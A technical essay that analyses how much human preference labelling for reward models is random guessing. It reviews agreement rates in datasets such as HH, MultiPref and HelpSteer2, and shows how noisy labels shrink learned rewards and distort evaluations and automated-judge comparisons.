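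Even a few gold items can improve an estimate of how common each class is. Where the judges' accuracy was only about 0.16, Zhang and Martinez reduced the average error in that estimate from 0.286 to 0.030 by revealing the true answers for 5% of the items (five to seven). However, they chose those items to match the true shares of the two classes, so the selection itself revealed much of what was being estimated. The revealed answers did not improve the classification of the other items. Knowing that 30% of responses are good does not show which ones they are if the raters can barely distinguish good responses from bad.

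Having experts rate a sample again is useful when no answer key exists. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimated that at least about 110 of the 800 sentence pairs were hard. If experts labelled those by coin toss and agreed on all the others, a new expert would match the benchmark's labels 93% of the time. Earlier replications had matched 91% to 96% of the labels. That range fits their account but does little to confirm it, since experts who each made independent errors on about 4% of pairs would agree equally often.

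A more informative sample would include items on which the original raters were unanimous, because unanimity hides shared mistakes. In the three-rater example, a response with three 1s is good with probability 0.96. If experts rejected 15 out of 100 such responses instead of the expected four or so, either the raters shared a mistake or the experts applied a different standard. Experts can share misconceptions too, so their agreement with the raters is less conclusive than their disagreement.

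Planted items are responses that researchers create with a known fault. For example, a researcher can insert an invented citation into a copy of a good response, then send the original and the altered copy to different raters. If both get similar scores, the raters did not notice the fault or did not think it important. An obvious fault identifies raters who are not reading, while a subtle one tests whether careful raters all miss the same thing. Raters will look too accurate if the planted faults are easier to spot than natural ones, and planted items can test only for mistakes that the researcher thought of.

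## How much of human preference labelling is random

An analyst needs at least three raters per item to separate accuracy from guessing in ordinary ratings. Two are enough for preference labels, because the developer controls which response appears first. If a computer picks the order at random, the better response comes first in half of the comparisons, so t = 0.5. A rater who guesses without favouring a position also picks the first response half the time, so p = 0.5. Only the accuracy a remains unknown, and the rate at which two raters agree determines it.

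### From agreement to accuracy

Two equally accurate raters who recognise the better response independently will both know it with probability a², and will then agree. Otherwise at least one of them is tossing a coin, and they agree half the time. Their agreement rate A is therefore

A = a² + (1 − a²) / 2 = (1 + a²) / 2

and so

a = √(2A − 1)

These estimates assume random response order, no position bias, and raters with equal accuracy and independent knowledge. If raters agree on 73% of comparisons, the share where each rater knows the better response is a = √0.46 = 0.68. Raters guess on the other 32% and get half of those right, so they pick the better response 84% of the time. Agreement of 63% gives a = √0.26 = 0.51 and 75% correct.

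If all raters instead know the same pairs and guess on the rest, their accuracy is a = 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. Agreement of 73% then gives an accuracy of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26. The share of correct labels equals the agreement rate.

These two estimates are also the limits on average accuracy when some pairs are easier than others. Chance agreement is 0.5, so an agreement rate of A gives a kappa of 2A − 1. Average accuracy lies between kappa and its square root, which is 0.46 to 0.68 when agreement is 73%.

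Position bias can raise estimated accuracy. If guessers pick the first response 70% of the time and both raters see the responses in the same order, raters with an accuracy of 0.6 will appear to have 0.62, and raters who know nothing will appear to have 0.40. A developer can prevent this by randomising the order separately for each rater.

### Published agreement rates

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators on HH, the company's early preference dataset. The two groups may differ in accuracy. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the agreement rate is A = (1 + a₁a₂) / 2, so 63% agreement determines only the product of the accuracies, 0.26. Both groups could have an accuracy of 0.51, or the researchers could be perfect and the annotators have an accuracy of 0.26.

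Wu asked 50 crowdworkers to compare 20 pairs each, drawn from 300 pairs of short responses in the same dataset. Workers had to be fluent in English and have an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks. Their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If both sets of labels were equally accurate, a would be 0.35, but with 1,000 choices, sampling error alone allows values from about 0.24 to 0.43. The range is wide because the formula is imprecise when agreement is close to 50%.

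In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 graduate students to relabel 720 HH pairs, with two students labelling each pair. The students had an hour's training, but the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. They could choose either response or neither. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and chose different responses on 19%. On the other 22%, only one of them chose a response.

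The accuracy estimate depends on how ties are treated. Students chose "neither" in 20% of ratings, which implies that both did so on about 9% of pairs and that both picked a response on 69%. They picked the same response on 50% of all pairs, so they agreed in 72.5% of the cases where both picked one, which gives an accuracy of 0.67. If a coin toss replaced every "neither", as it might if students had to choose, agreement would be 65.5% and accuracy 0.56.

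In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two larger datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters judged each pair, either calling a tie or choosing the better response and saying whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs before exclusions. Three to five raters scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues used the difference between the two scores as the preference. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

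*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 for 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues, with three raters per pair and three possible labels. In *TaP* (2025), people judged two responses to each of 300 prompts, with ties allowed. Their agreement approached 80%, above the 60% to 75% range that the paper uses for comparison.

| Comparison of labels | Agreement or kappa | Accuracy if raters know pairs independently | Accuracy if they know the same pairs |
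|---|---|---|---|
| Wu: crowdworkers and existing HH labels | 56.1% | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| HH: researchers and annotators | 63% | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| MultiPref, four raters | kappa 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, ties replaced by coin tosses | 65.5% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| HelpSteer2 before exclusions | kappa 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, ties left out | 72.5% | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Dementia-care dialogues | kappa 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
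| *TaP* | 80% | 0.77 | 0.60 |

None of these studies fits a guessing model to its labels. The accuracies are converted from the published rates under varying assumptions. The rows with a kappa involve more than two categories, so their conversions also assume that guesses follow the proportions of the true classes. The *TaP* row treats its three options as two. If guessers chose "tie" as often as each response, the two estimates would be 0.84 and 0.70.

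Even assuming that raters' knowledge is independent, the table implies that between 23% and 65% of labels are random. Much of this range may come from differences in the material, since two nearly identical responses are harder to compare than a good one and a bad one. The estimates also treat every difference of opinion as guessing. They count shared habits as knowledge, so raters who always picked the longer response would agree perfectly and have an estimated accuracy of 1.

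### How exclusions change the rates

Developers often publish agreement rates only after removing ratings that disagree. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the initial helpfulness ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.465. The developers then removed raters they considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others, and kept the three ratings out of up to five that agreed most. Kappa rose to 0.706. By the square-root rule, accuracy would appear to rise from 0.68 to 0.84.

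Some of that improvement may be real, but the selection would raise agreement even if every rating were random. If five raters each chose between two options by tossing a coin, at least three would always match, and keeping only three matching ratings would give 100% agreement. The effect is smaller on a scale with more steps, but it remains. The same caution applies to the kappa of 0.89 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3-Preference, which would imply an accuracy of 0.94.

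Wang and colleagues recruited over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, and gave the science and coding questions to people with relevant degrees or work experience. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions. These figures provide no evidence that specialists label less randomly, although the selection could be hiding a difference, and specialists also had harder questions.

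The average preference in that dataset was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so raters as a group hardly favoured either position. This supports setting p to one half, although individual raters could still have opposite biases that cancel out in the average.

### Slight and strong preferences

When two students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's data chose opposite responses, at least one of them usually rated their choice "much better" rather than "a little better", which suggests that most disagreements were not near misses. Overall, 45% of choices were rated "much better". Opposite choices made up 19% of pairs. This includes about 13% where at least one student said "much better" and the remaining 6% where both said "a little better".

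Both students called the difference small in about 32% of their opposite choices. If opposing students had picked their strength ratings independently, the expected share would be 0.55², or 30%. Opposite choices were therefore about as emphatic as choices in general, which fits guessing or real differences of opinion better than it fits near misses.

The cut-point chosen on a scale of preference strength can also reverse a comparison between datasets. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. When they counted only pairs with a significant preference in each direction, the shares were 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. However, HelpSteer2's preferences came from separate scores, so "significant" did not mean the same thing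 in both datasets.

Labelling companies' conventions may also move the cuts. In HelpSteer3-Preference, combined ratings from one company clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while those from another clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the second company's prompts were easier.

When the response order is random, t = 0.5 only at the cut between the two responses. At a cut such as "much better or not", t and p are unknown again, so the analyst needs the three-rater formula. None of these studies reports the counts needed to plot accuracy against the cut-point. MultiPref would be a good place to start, because Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels. Its four labels per pair could also help show whether raters guess on the same pairs, because two-against-two splits would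 then be more common.

### When the same person judges again

Repeated judgements are more direct evidence of randomness. The ten people described earlier who repeated their comparisons after three days chose the same response 68% of the time. If their guesses on the two occasions were independent, the formula for repeated answers gives 0.60 as the probability h that a label was a real opinion, so 40% of the labels were random. When the first choice was "much better", h is 0.69, and when it was "slightly better", h is 0.42. These figures are rough because they come from only 75 comparisons.

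Dsouza and Kovatchev's students also judged every pair twice, but in different formats. They chose between the responses at one time and scored each response alone from 1 to 5 at another. The two formats agreed in 60% of cases, including those where both gave a tie. They favoured opposite responses in 12%, compared with 19% when two different students made direct choices.

If ties were equally common in both formats, as Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest, students who favoured a response in both formats favoured the same one about 82% of the time. That gives h = 0.80, or 20% random labels, compared with the 33% implied by agreement between different students. On these assumptions, much of the apparent randomness came from stable differences between people, and two students giving their real opinions would still disagree on about 15% of pairs. The 20% may be too high, because some answers may have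 changed only because scoring and comparing draw attention to different things. If each student was unsure about the same pairs both times, it is too low, and the figure would be 36%.

Wu tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer. In four of each participant's 20 comparisons, Wu showed them the response they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate".

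This does not mean that 91% of the choices were random, because a person can choose for a good reason and then forget the wording, especially when the rejected response is no longer visible. Some people may also have noticed a swap but not wanted to object. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had reported none of their swaps described the manipulation, and some justifications matched the response the person had originally chosen. The experiment is better evidence that written justifications are a poor attention check. Justifications for unnoticed swaps were similar in length and timing to genuine ones, so a developer could not have used those features to find them.

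### Reasons found after the fact

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreements are not simple noise. They sorted examples of disagreement from both datasets by cause and linked over 75% of them to factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt. Verbosity was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, a person who asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift might reasonably prefer either a 53-word answer or a 356-word one.

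These explanations are plausible, but they do not show how many labels were random. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses, without asking the raters. Their ten categories include mistakes in the responses but not carelessness by raters, so a random choice between a long response and a short one could be classified as a disagreement about verbosity. The same categories could be applied to pairs on which all raters agreed. If verbosity seemed relevant to nearly as many of those pairs, it would not explain the disagreements. Ghafouri and colleagues' checks on non-attitudes, described earlier, test for randomness more directly because they look for changes in the same person's answers.

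### Large and small differences in quality

Under the simple guessing model, a rater who clicks at random on a fifth of pairs will be wrong on about a tenth of even the easiest ones, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model a rater will almost never be wrong on those.

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", and asked 51 practising lawyers to judge them. In 300 comparisons that they later used for a follow-up, lawyers preferred excellent answers to intermediate ones 74.4% of the time and to good ones 64.2% of the time. These rates correspond to accuracies of 0.49 and 0.28. In Bradley-Terry terms, excellent answers are 1.07 points above intermediate ones and 0.58 above good ones, roughly what evenly spaced levels would give. However, the difference between the two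 rates is close to the limit of what sampling error could explain.

The larger gap also limits how many choices could have been random. Random choices are wrong half the time, so an error rate of 25.6% means that at most 51% of those choices were random. The real share could be much lower, because some answers the model wrote to be "excellent" may have been worse than the answers they were paired with. GPT-5.4, which Yang and colleagues used to check the levels, preferred excellent answers to good ones only 69 times out of 100. Pairs in which one response is obviously bad would give a tighter limit.

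### Scoring and comparing

Yang and colleagues compared two ways of collecting judgements. Lawyers chose between two answers for half of the tasks, and for the other half they scored each answer against criteria that legal experts had written for the task. They made 1,530 choices and gave 1,539 scores. The rank correlation with the intended order of the three levels averaged 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for scores. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a score.

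The gap was much smaller for individual judgements. Lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time, and the scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The rank correlations differ more because they combine about 17 judgements for each comparison or level. If every judgement were independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. So the correlation of 0.908 shows that lawyers' choices worked well when pooled, not that a single label was reliable.

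Length explains part of the result. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. In the follow-up, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answers and rewrote the weaker ones to be longer, and preference for the excellent answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helped the excellent answers in the original comparisons as much as it hurt them in the follow-up, it accounts for about two-thirds of their original advantage. However, longer legal answers may contain more useful analysis, so this does not prove that the lawyers were biased.

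The low figure for scores could also reflect the criteria rather than careless raters. About three-quarters of comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the criteria often failed to separate the levels. In the 206 cases where several lawyers scored the same answer, their agreement was moderate, at 0.442. They seem to have been consistently measuring something other than the quality that Yang and colleagues had tried to vary.

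Dsouza and Kovatchev found no advantage in comparing responses over scoring them. Agreement on which response was better, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for choices inferred from scores. Their students gave one overall score without a list of criteria, which may be why the results differ from those in *JudgmentBench*. The problem in *JudgmentBench* could be its criteria rather than scoring itself. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, offers some support for this by describing a test on US exams. In that test, an automated judge that compared answers using the grading criteria did no better than one that scored them separately.

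Comparisons do have one statistical advantage over rating scales, because raters can often agree by chance on a scale where most responses get the same score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that a rule that ignored the response matched 60% of a sample of HelpSteer2 scores exactly. Such a rule would match only 50% of preference labels if the two responses were in random order. In six other sets of ratings, individual raters had weighted kappas of 0.29 to 0.52 with the average of their colleagues' ratings, similar to the range for preferences in the table above.

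### Datasets with one label per comparison

HH and PRISM have only one rater per prompt, so their labels cannot be used to calculate an agreement rate. The studies by Wu and by Dsouza and Kovatchev were possible only because they collected new labels. Another dataset, used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, has one labeller for most comparisons and several for a small subset. The agreement rate in such a subset applies to the other comparisons only if the dataset's developers chose the subset at random. If they requested extra labels for difficult pairs, the estimate would be too low.

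*JudgmentBench* has the same limitation despite its 1,530 choices. Yang and colleagues generated 50 versions of each answer, so two lawyers compared exactly the same pair only three times. They report that a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers on 66.2% of comparisons between the same two levels. But those other lawyers had mostly read different answers, and a majority is more accurate than one person, so putting 66.2% into the formula would give a meaningless result.

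Single labels can still give a lower limit on accuracy. If a model predicts new labels correctly with probability A, and raters' errors are random, then the labels' accuracy is at least 2A − 1, because even a perfect model would predict labels of that accuracy correctly only with probability A. Wu trained a small model on HH labels after swapping 30% of them, and it correctly predicted more than 61% of the unaltered test labels. The original labels must therefore have an accuracy of at least 0.22, although this figure includes the effect of any shared habits the model learned to predict, such as a preference for longer responses.

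## What random labels do to reward models and evaluations

A rater who guesses between two responses picks the worse one half the time. If the responses appear in random order and raters have an accuracy of a, the share of labels that favour the worse response, or *flip rate*, is

flip rate = (1 − a) / 2

An accuracy of 0.6 gives a flip rate of 20%, and an accuracy of 0.3 gives 35%. A developer with one label per comparison cannot tell which labels are flipped, so the reward model learns from the flipped labels too.

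### Shrunken rewards

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an attentive person prefers the first response with probability σ(d) if its true score is d points higher. Suppose a share a of labels come from attentive people and the rest from coin tosses. The share of labels that favour the first response is then

observed share = aσ(d) + (1 − a) / 2

This always lies between (1 − a)/2 and (1 + a)/2. With a = 0.6, even a perfect response paired with a terrible one wins only 80% of the labels. Training fits the scores to the observed shares, so the learned differences are too small:

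| True difference in score | Share preferring the better response, attentive raters | Observed share, a = 0.6 | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

The better response still wins more than half the labels in every row. So if a is the same for all pairs and there are enough labels, random labels don't reverse the order of any two responses that raters compare directly.

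Small reward differences are multiplied by about a, which a developer can offset. In Liu and colleagues' formula for adjusting the language model, τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting version. Shrinking every reward difference to 60% has the same effect as dividing τ by 0.6, so a developer who picks τ by testing the finished model will unknowingly correct part of the problem. Large differences shrink more, and no single τ can restore them. A response that is 4 points worse than the alternative should lose twice as much reward as one that is 2 points worse, but in the table it loses only a third more.

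Uneven shrinkage can also put responses in the wrong order if raters never compare them directly. Suppose response A is 4 points better than C, and B is 3.8 points better than C. Raters compare A directly with C, but they compare B only with D, which is halfway between B and C in quality, and then compare D with C. The reward model learns a lead of 1.32 for A over C. It learns leads of about 0.95 for B over D and for D over C, which add up to 1.91, so it ranks B above A.

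Random labels also carry less information. For two responses of nearly equal quality, a developer needs 1/a² times as many labels to estimate the difference in quality with the same precision, which is 2.8 times as many when a = 0.6 and 11 times when a = 0.3.

### When guessing depends on the response

Raters probably notice some qualities more easily than others. Suppose better formatting is worth 1 point and better factual accuracy 2 points. When two responses differ only in formatting, 90% of labels come from people who noticed the difference. When they differ only in factual accuracy, 40% do, because checking facts takes time. The reward model learns a difference of 0.89 for formatting and 0.63 for factual accuracy. Given a well-formatted response with errors and a plain one without, it will score the first higher, although the second is better by 1 point.

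Guesses can also favour a visible feature, such as length. If raters who guess choose the longer response with probability g, it wins a share aσ(d) + (1 − a)g of the labels, where d is now the longer response's true lead. With a = 0.6 and g = 0.8, it wins 62% of the labels when the two responses are equally good. It still wins most of them when it is half a point worse, and the shorter response gets the higher score only if it is better by more than 0.85 points. Collecting more labels would make the reward model more confident in this mistake. Randomising the order of the responses would not help, because order does not change which one is longer.

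### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows the flip rate can change the training loss to allow for it. Let ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) be the usual loss when the reward model scores the recorded winner d points above the loser, and let ε be the flip rate. The corrected loss is

corrected loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] / a

The subtracted term cancels the average contribution of the flipped labels, and dividing by a = 1 − 2ε restores the original scale. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) apply this correction to direct preference optimisation in *Provably robust DPO*.

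Suppose the flip rate is 0.2 and the reward model scores the better response 1 point higher. The corrected loss is −0.02 if the label is right and 1.65 if it is wrong. With 80% of labels right, the average is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss would be if every label were right.

The correction removes the bias but increases the variance. In this example, the losses for right and wrong labels differ by 1 without the correction and by 1.67 with it. The variance due to label errors rises by a factor of 1/a², so a small dataset may give a worse reward model with the correction than without it. The corrected loss also has no lower limit, so a large reward model can memorise the training pairs and keep reducing its loss by raising every recorded winner's lead, including those of winners that raters picked by mistake.

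Correcting labels with a wrong flip rate can do more harm than not correcting them. Suppose the true difference is 2 points and the true accuracy is 0.6. Without correction, the learned difference is 0.99. Assuming an accuracy of 0.8 gives 1.30, which is closer to the truth, but assuming 0.5 gives 3.10, which is further from it. If the better response wins 80% of the labels, assuming 0.5 implies that 110% of attentive people prefer it, and the learned difference grows without limit. Developers could easily make an error of this size, because the 63% agreement reported for HH is consistent with an accuracy of 0.51 or 0.26, depending on whether raters guess on the same pairs.

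A safer alternative is to keep ordinary maximum likelihood and put the guessing into the model:

loss = −log[aσ(d) + (1 − a) / 2]

This loss has a lower limit and gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the current scores. With a = 0.6, a recorded winner that trails by 5 points changes the scores about a fiftieth as much as it would under the ordinary loss. This reduces the harm from careless clicks, but it also discounts a correct label from the only rater who noticed an invented citation.

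### Swapped labels and real disagreement

Researchers can test these ideas by swapping a known share of labels at random. Swapping a share s multiplies the labels' accuracy by 1 − 2s. Wu's 30% swap on HH would reduce an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.20, so only about 60% of the training labels would favour the better response. The model trained on the swapped labels matched 61% of the unaltered labels, as expected if random swaps shrink differences without reversing them.

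Experiments that swap labels at random are a favourable test for the corrected loss, because the added errors are spread evenly and are unrelated to length or difficulty. The original labels also contain errors. If 20% of them are already wrong and a researcher swaps 10% of all labels at random, about 26% will be wrong. Setting the loss's assumed flip rate to 10% would at best recover the original labels, including their errors.

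In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used the disagreements already present in MultiPref (227 raters) and HelpSteer2, rather than adding artificial errors. Their method fits a Dawid-Skene table for each rater with three classes: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. It replaces the raters' votes with the most probable class and drops the pairs it classifies as ties.

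Each rater's reliability score is the average of the three entries for correct labels in that rater's table. The score overstates accuracy because it includes correct guesses, and a rater who always guesses would score 0.33. Under the guessing model, accuracy is a = (3 × score − 1) / 2, so the mean scores of 0.646 for MultiPref and 0.617 for HelpSteer2 correspond to accuracies of 0.47 and 0.43.

The method also gives each remaining pair a weight based on how far its raters agreed. Ties are left out, and reliable raters count for more. If H is the entropy of the weighted vote, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 for an even split, then

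weight = ½[tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1]

With λ = 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.51, so the contested pair still has more than half the influence of the unanimous one. A pair with a single rater always counts as unanimous, so the weights cannot help with most preference datasets.

Huang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use automated judges to compare a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The table gives the win rates for Llama trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation:

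| Training labels | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary combined votes | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary votes, least confident ones removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated labels only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Estimated labels and weights | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the estimated labels. The weights alone made two of the three results slightly worse.

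With the new labels, 32 of 36 win rates rose and four fell by up to 1.1 points across both language models, both datasets and three training methods. Huang and colleagues mark 15 of the gains as statistically significant. Ten of those came from SimPO, which had performed badly on HelpSteer2 without the new labels. With SimPO on HelpSteer2, the new labels raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.3% to 25.6%, but the model had scored 31.6% before any of this training.

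It is unclear how much of the benefit came from knowing which raters were reliable. The method also removed many contested pairs, since the share of pairs classified as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. The comparison that removed unconfident votes relied on how confident raters said they were. Removing the same number of pairs with the most divided votes would be a better test. HelpSteer2 also has no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated the first rating of every pair as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. Gains on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that tracking individual raters helps.

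If the model wrongly classifies a consistent minority as unreliable raters, as in the earlier example of information and support raters, this method will train the language model mainly on the majority's preferences. The benchmarks might not show any loss, because they measure what an automated judge prefers.

### Scores against imperfect labels

Random labels also lower the scores of models that people test against them. Suppose a model, such as a reward model or an automated judge, picks the better response with probability q, and a human label is right with probability (1 + a)/2. The model matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

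measured accuracy = q(1 + a)/2 + (1 − q)(1 − a)/2 = 0.5 + a(q − 0.5)

With a = 0.7, a perfect model scores 85%, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 78%, and one with 80% scores 71%. A score above 85% would mean that the model shared some of the raters' errors, for example by also preferring longer responses, or that the estimate of a was too low.

Reversing the formula gives an estimate of true accuracy, q = 0.5 + (measured accuracy − 0.5)/a. Wu's model matched 61% of the test labels, so if a is 0.51 for HH, the model picked the better response about 72% of the time. The estimate depends heavily on a. A measured accuracy of 78% means a true accuracy of 97% if a is 0.6, 90% if a is 0.7, and 85% if a is 0.8.

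Random labels don't change which of two models scores higher if the models' errors are unrelated to the raters', but they narrow the gap between the scores, which makes it harder to detect. With perfect labels, an evaluator needs about 200 items per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that scores 90% and one that scores 80%. When a = 0.7, the same models score 78% and 71%, and the evaluator needs about 600 items per model. Testing both models on the same items and labels reduces this to about 410, assuming that the models' errors are independent of each other. Fewer items are needed because a wrong label affects both scores equally when the models choose the same response.

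Ratings of single responses need a different correction, because raters who guess may say "good" more or less often than is warranted. In the earlier example, 30% of responses were good but raters rated 38% good, because they had an accuracy of 0.6 and otherwise guessed, saying "good" half the time. If a second group with an accuracy of 0.8 rated an equally good model, it would rate 34% of responses good. A company that used different raters for two versions of its model could mistake this four-point difference for a change in quality.

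In *HERO*, Ruan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) correct for rater errors using records from earlier evaluations. They estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity from past items that experts also labelled, then find the share of good responses that best explains the new ratings. In one of their datasets, seven raters' agreement with the experts ranged from below 40% to above 80%. A second step reduces the variance of the estimate by using features of the prompts, whose averages are known more precisely from the large historical dataset. Halving the variance would make an estimate from 500 rated items as precise as one from 1,000 without this step.

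The correction assumes that raters make errors at the same rates on new material as on old. This is doubtful if a newer model's mistakes are harder to spot. Raters' sensitivity and specificity would then both be lower than previously measured, and the corrected score would be wrong.

### When an automated judge seems to match people

Developers often defend an automated judge by showing that it agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. Suppose raters have an accuracy of 0.7, meaning that each independently knows the answer for 70% of pairs and guesses between the two options on the rest. Each rater is then right on 85% of pairs, and two raters agree on 74.5%. A judge that is right on 85% of pairs agrees with a rater equally often, so it has matched a single rater, who is wrong on 15% of pairs.

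The test is even easier to pass if the developer compares the judge with a majority vote. A majority of three such raters is right 93.9% of the time, so a judge that is right on only 80% of pairs will match it 76% of the time. That is higher than the 74.5% agreement between individual people, even though the judge is less accurate than any one of them.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, found a similar effect in real data. They used MNLI, in which five people judged how each pair of sentences was related, and compared the human majority with labels from Claude Sonnet 3. The values are Krippendorff's alpha:

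| Items | Share of items | People with each other | Human majority with the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge looks slightly better than a person, but it clearly made mistakes on the items where people were unanimous, and those mistakes don't show up in the overall figure.

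They also simulated a judge that labels at random. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, any third answer must match one of them, so the random judge looks better than the people on every such question. Its poor performance becomes obvious only when the human labels agree on most items.

Reporting results separately for unanimous items is therefore useful, but 1.00 is not a fair target for the judge, because the analyst selected those items for perfect agreement. If raters have an accuracy of 0.7, meaning that each independently knows the answer to a yes-or-no item with probability 0.7 and otherwise guesses at random, a sixth rater would match five unanimous raters only 85% of the time. The unanimous label would almost always be right, which makes these items a good test of the judge's accuracy. However, they are likely to be easier than average, and unanimous raters can share a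 misconception.

### More raters or more items

An evaluator with a fixed budget can buy several ratings of each item or one rating each of more items. If each item has a correct answer and raters with accuracy a know items independently, the majority vote of three raters has an accuracy of a(3 − a²)/2. This is at most 1.5 times a, so it reduces the number of items needed by a factor of at most 1.5² = 2.25, but each item needs three times as many ratings. Single ratings of more items are therefore always more efficient if new items are free.

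For the two models with true accuracies of 90% and 80%, the evaluator needs about 410 items with one rating each, or 257 with three. The second plan uses 771 ratings, so it is cheaper only if producing an item costs more than about 2.4 times as much as a single rating, as it might if a lawyer had to write each test question. If raters guess on the same items, a majority vote adds nothing, and buying more items is always the better choice.

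More ratings per item are worth buying when each label matters, as in a small set of safety tests that a company will reuse for years. An analyst also needs them to estimate a, or to find out how raters' opinions on an item divide.

The accuracy results in *Forest vs Tree* by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, support using few raters. Google's advice based on the study may seem to contradict this. Korn and Welty (2026) wrote in *Building better AI benchmarks*, on Google's research blog, that one to five raters per item are often too few. The news site The Decoder reported in *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* that reliable benchmarks need at least ten.

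The study simulated evaluations of two models. For each item, the simulator drew a probability for each rating category and used these probabilities to generate K human ratings and K answers from model A, so A's answers followed the same distribution as the human ratings. Model B used the same probabilities mixed with noise. Pandita and colleagues fitted the simulator to five sets of real ratings and tested whether an evaluator could tell that A was better. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 (the blog post calls this the number of items) and the number per item, K, from 1 to 500.

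They used several measures of performance. *Accuracy* was how often a model's most common answer matched the most common human rating. *Total variation* was the distance between the full distributions of model answers and human ratings. The table gives the smallest budget that detected the difference when noise made up 30% of B's probabilities, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget:

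| Ratings of | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive comments (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

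One or two raters were best for accuracy in four of the five cases. With many raters, the noise averages out, B's most common answer becomes the same as A's, and the difference disappears. Total variation needs many raters because two ratings give little information about how opinion is distributed. Korn and Welty make this distinction in their post, but The Decoder omits it when it gives the figure "at least ten".

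The budgets for total variation are less practical than they look. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item covers only eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 raters covers a single tweet. Such small samples work in the simulation because B is worse in the same way on every item and the simulated tweets differ little in how people rate them. A real model might be fine on most prompts and dangerous on a few, and an evaluator with eight items would probably miss the problem. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

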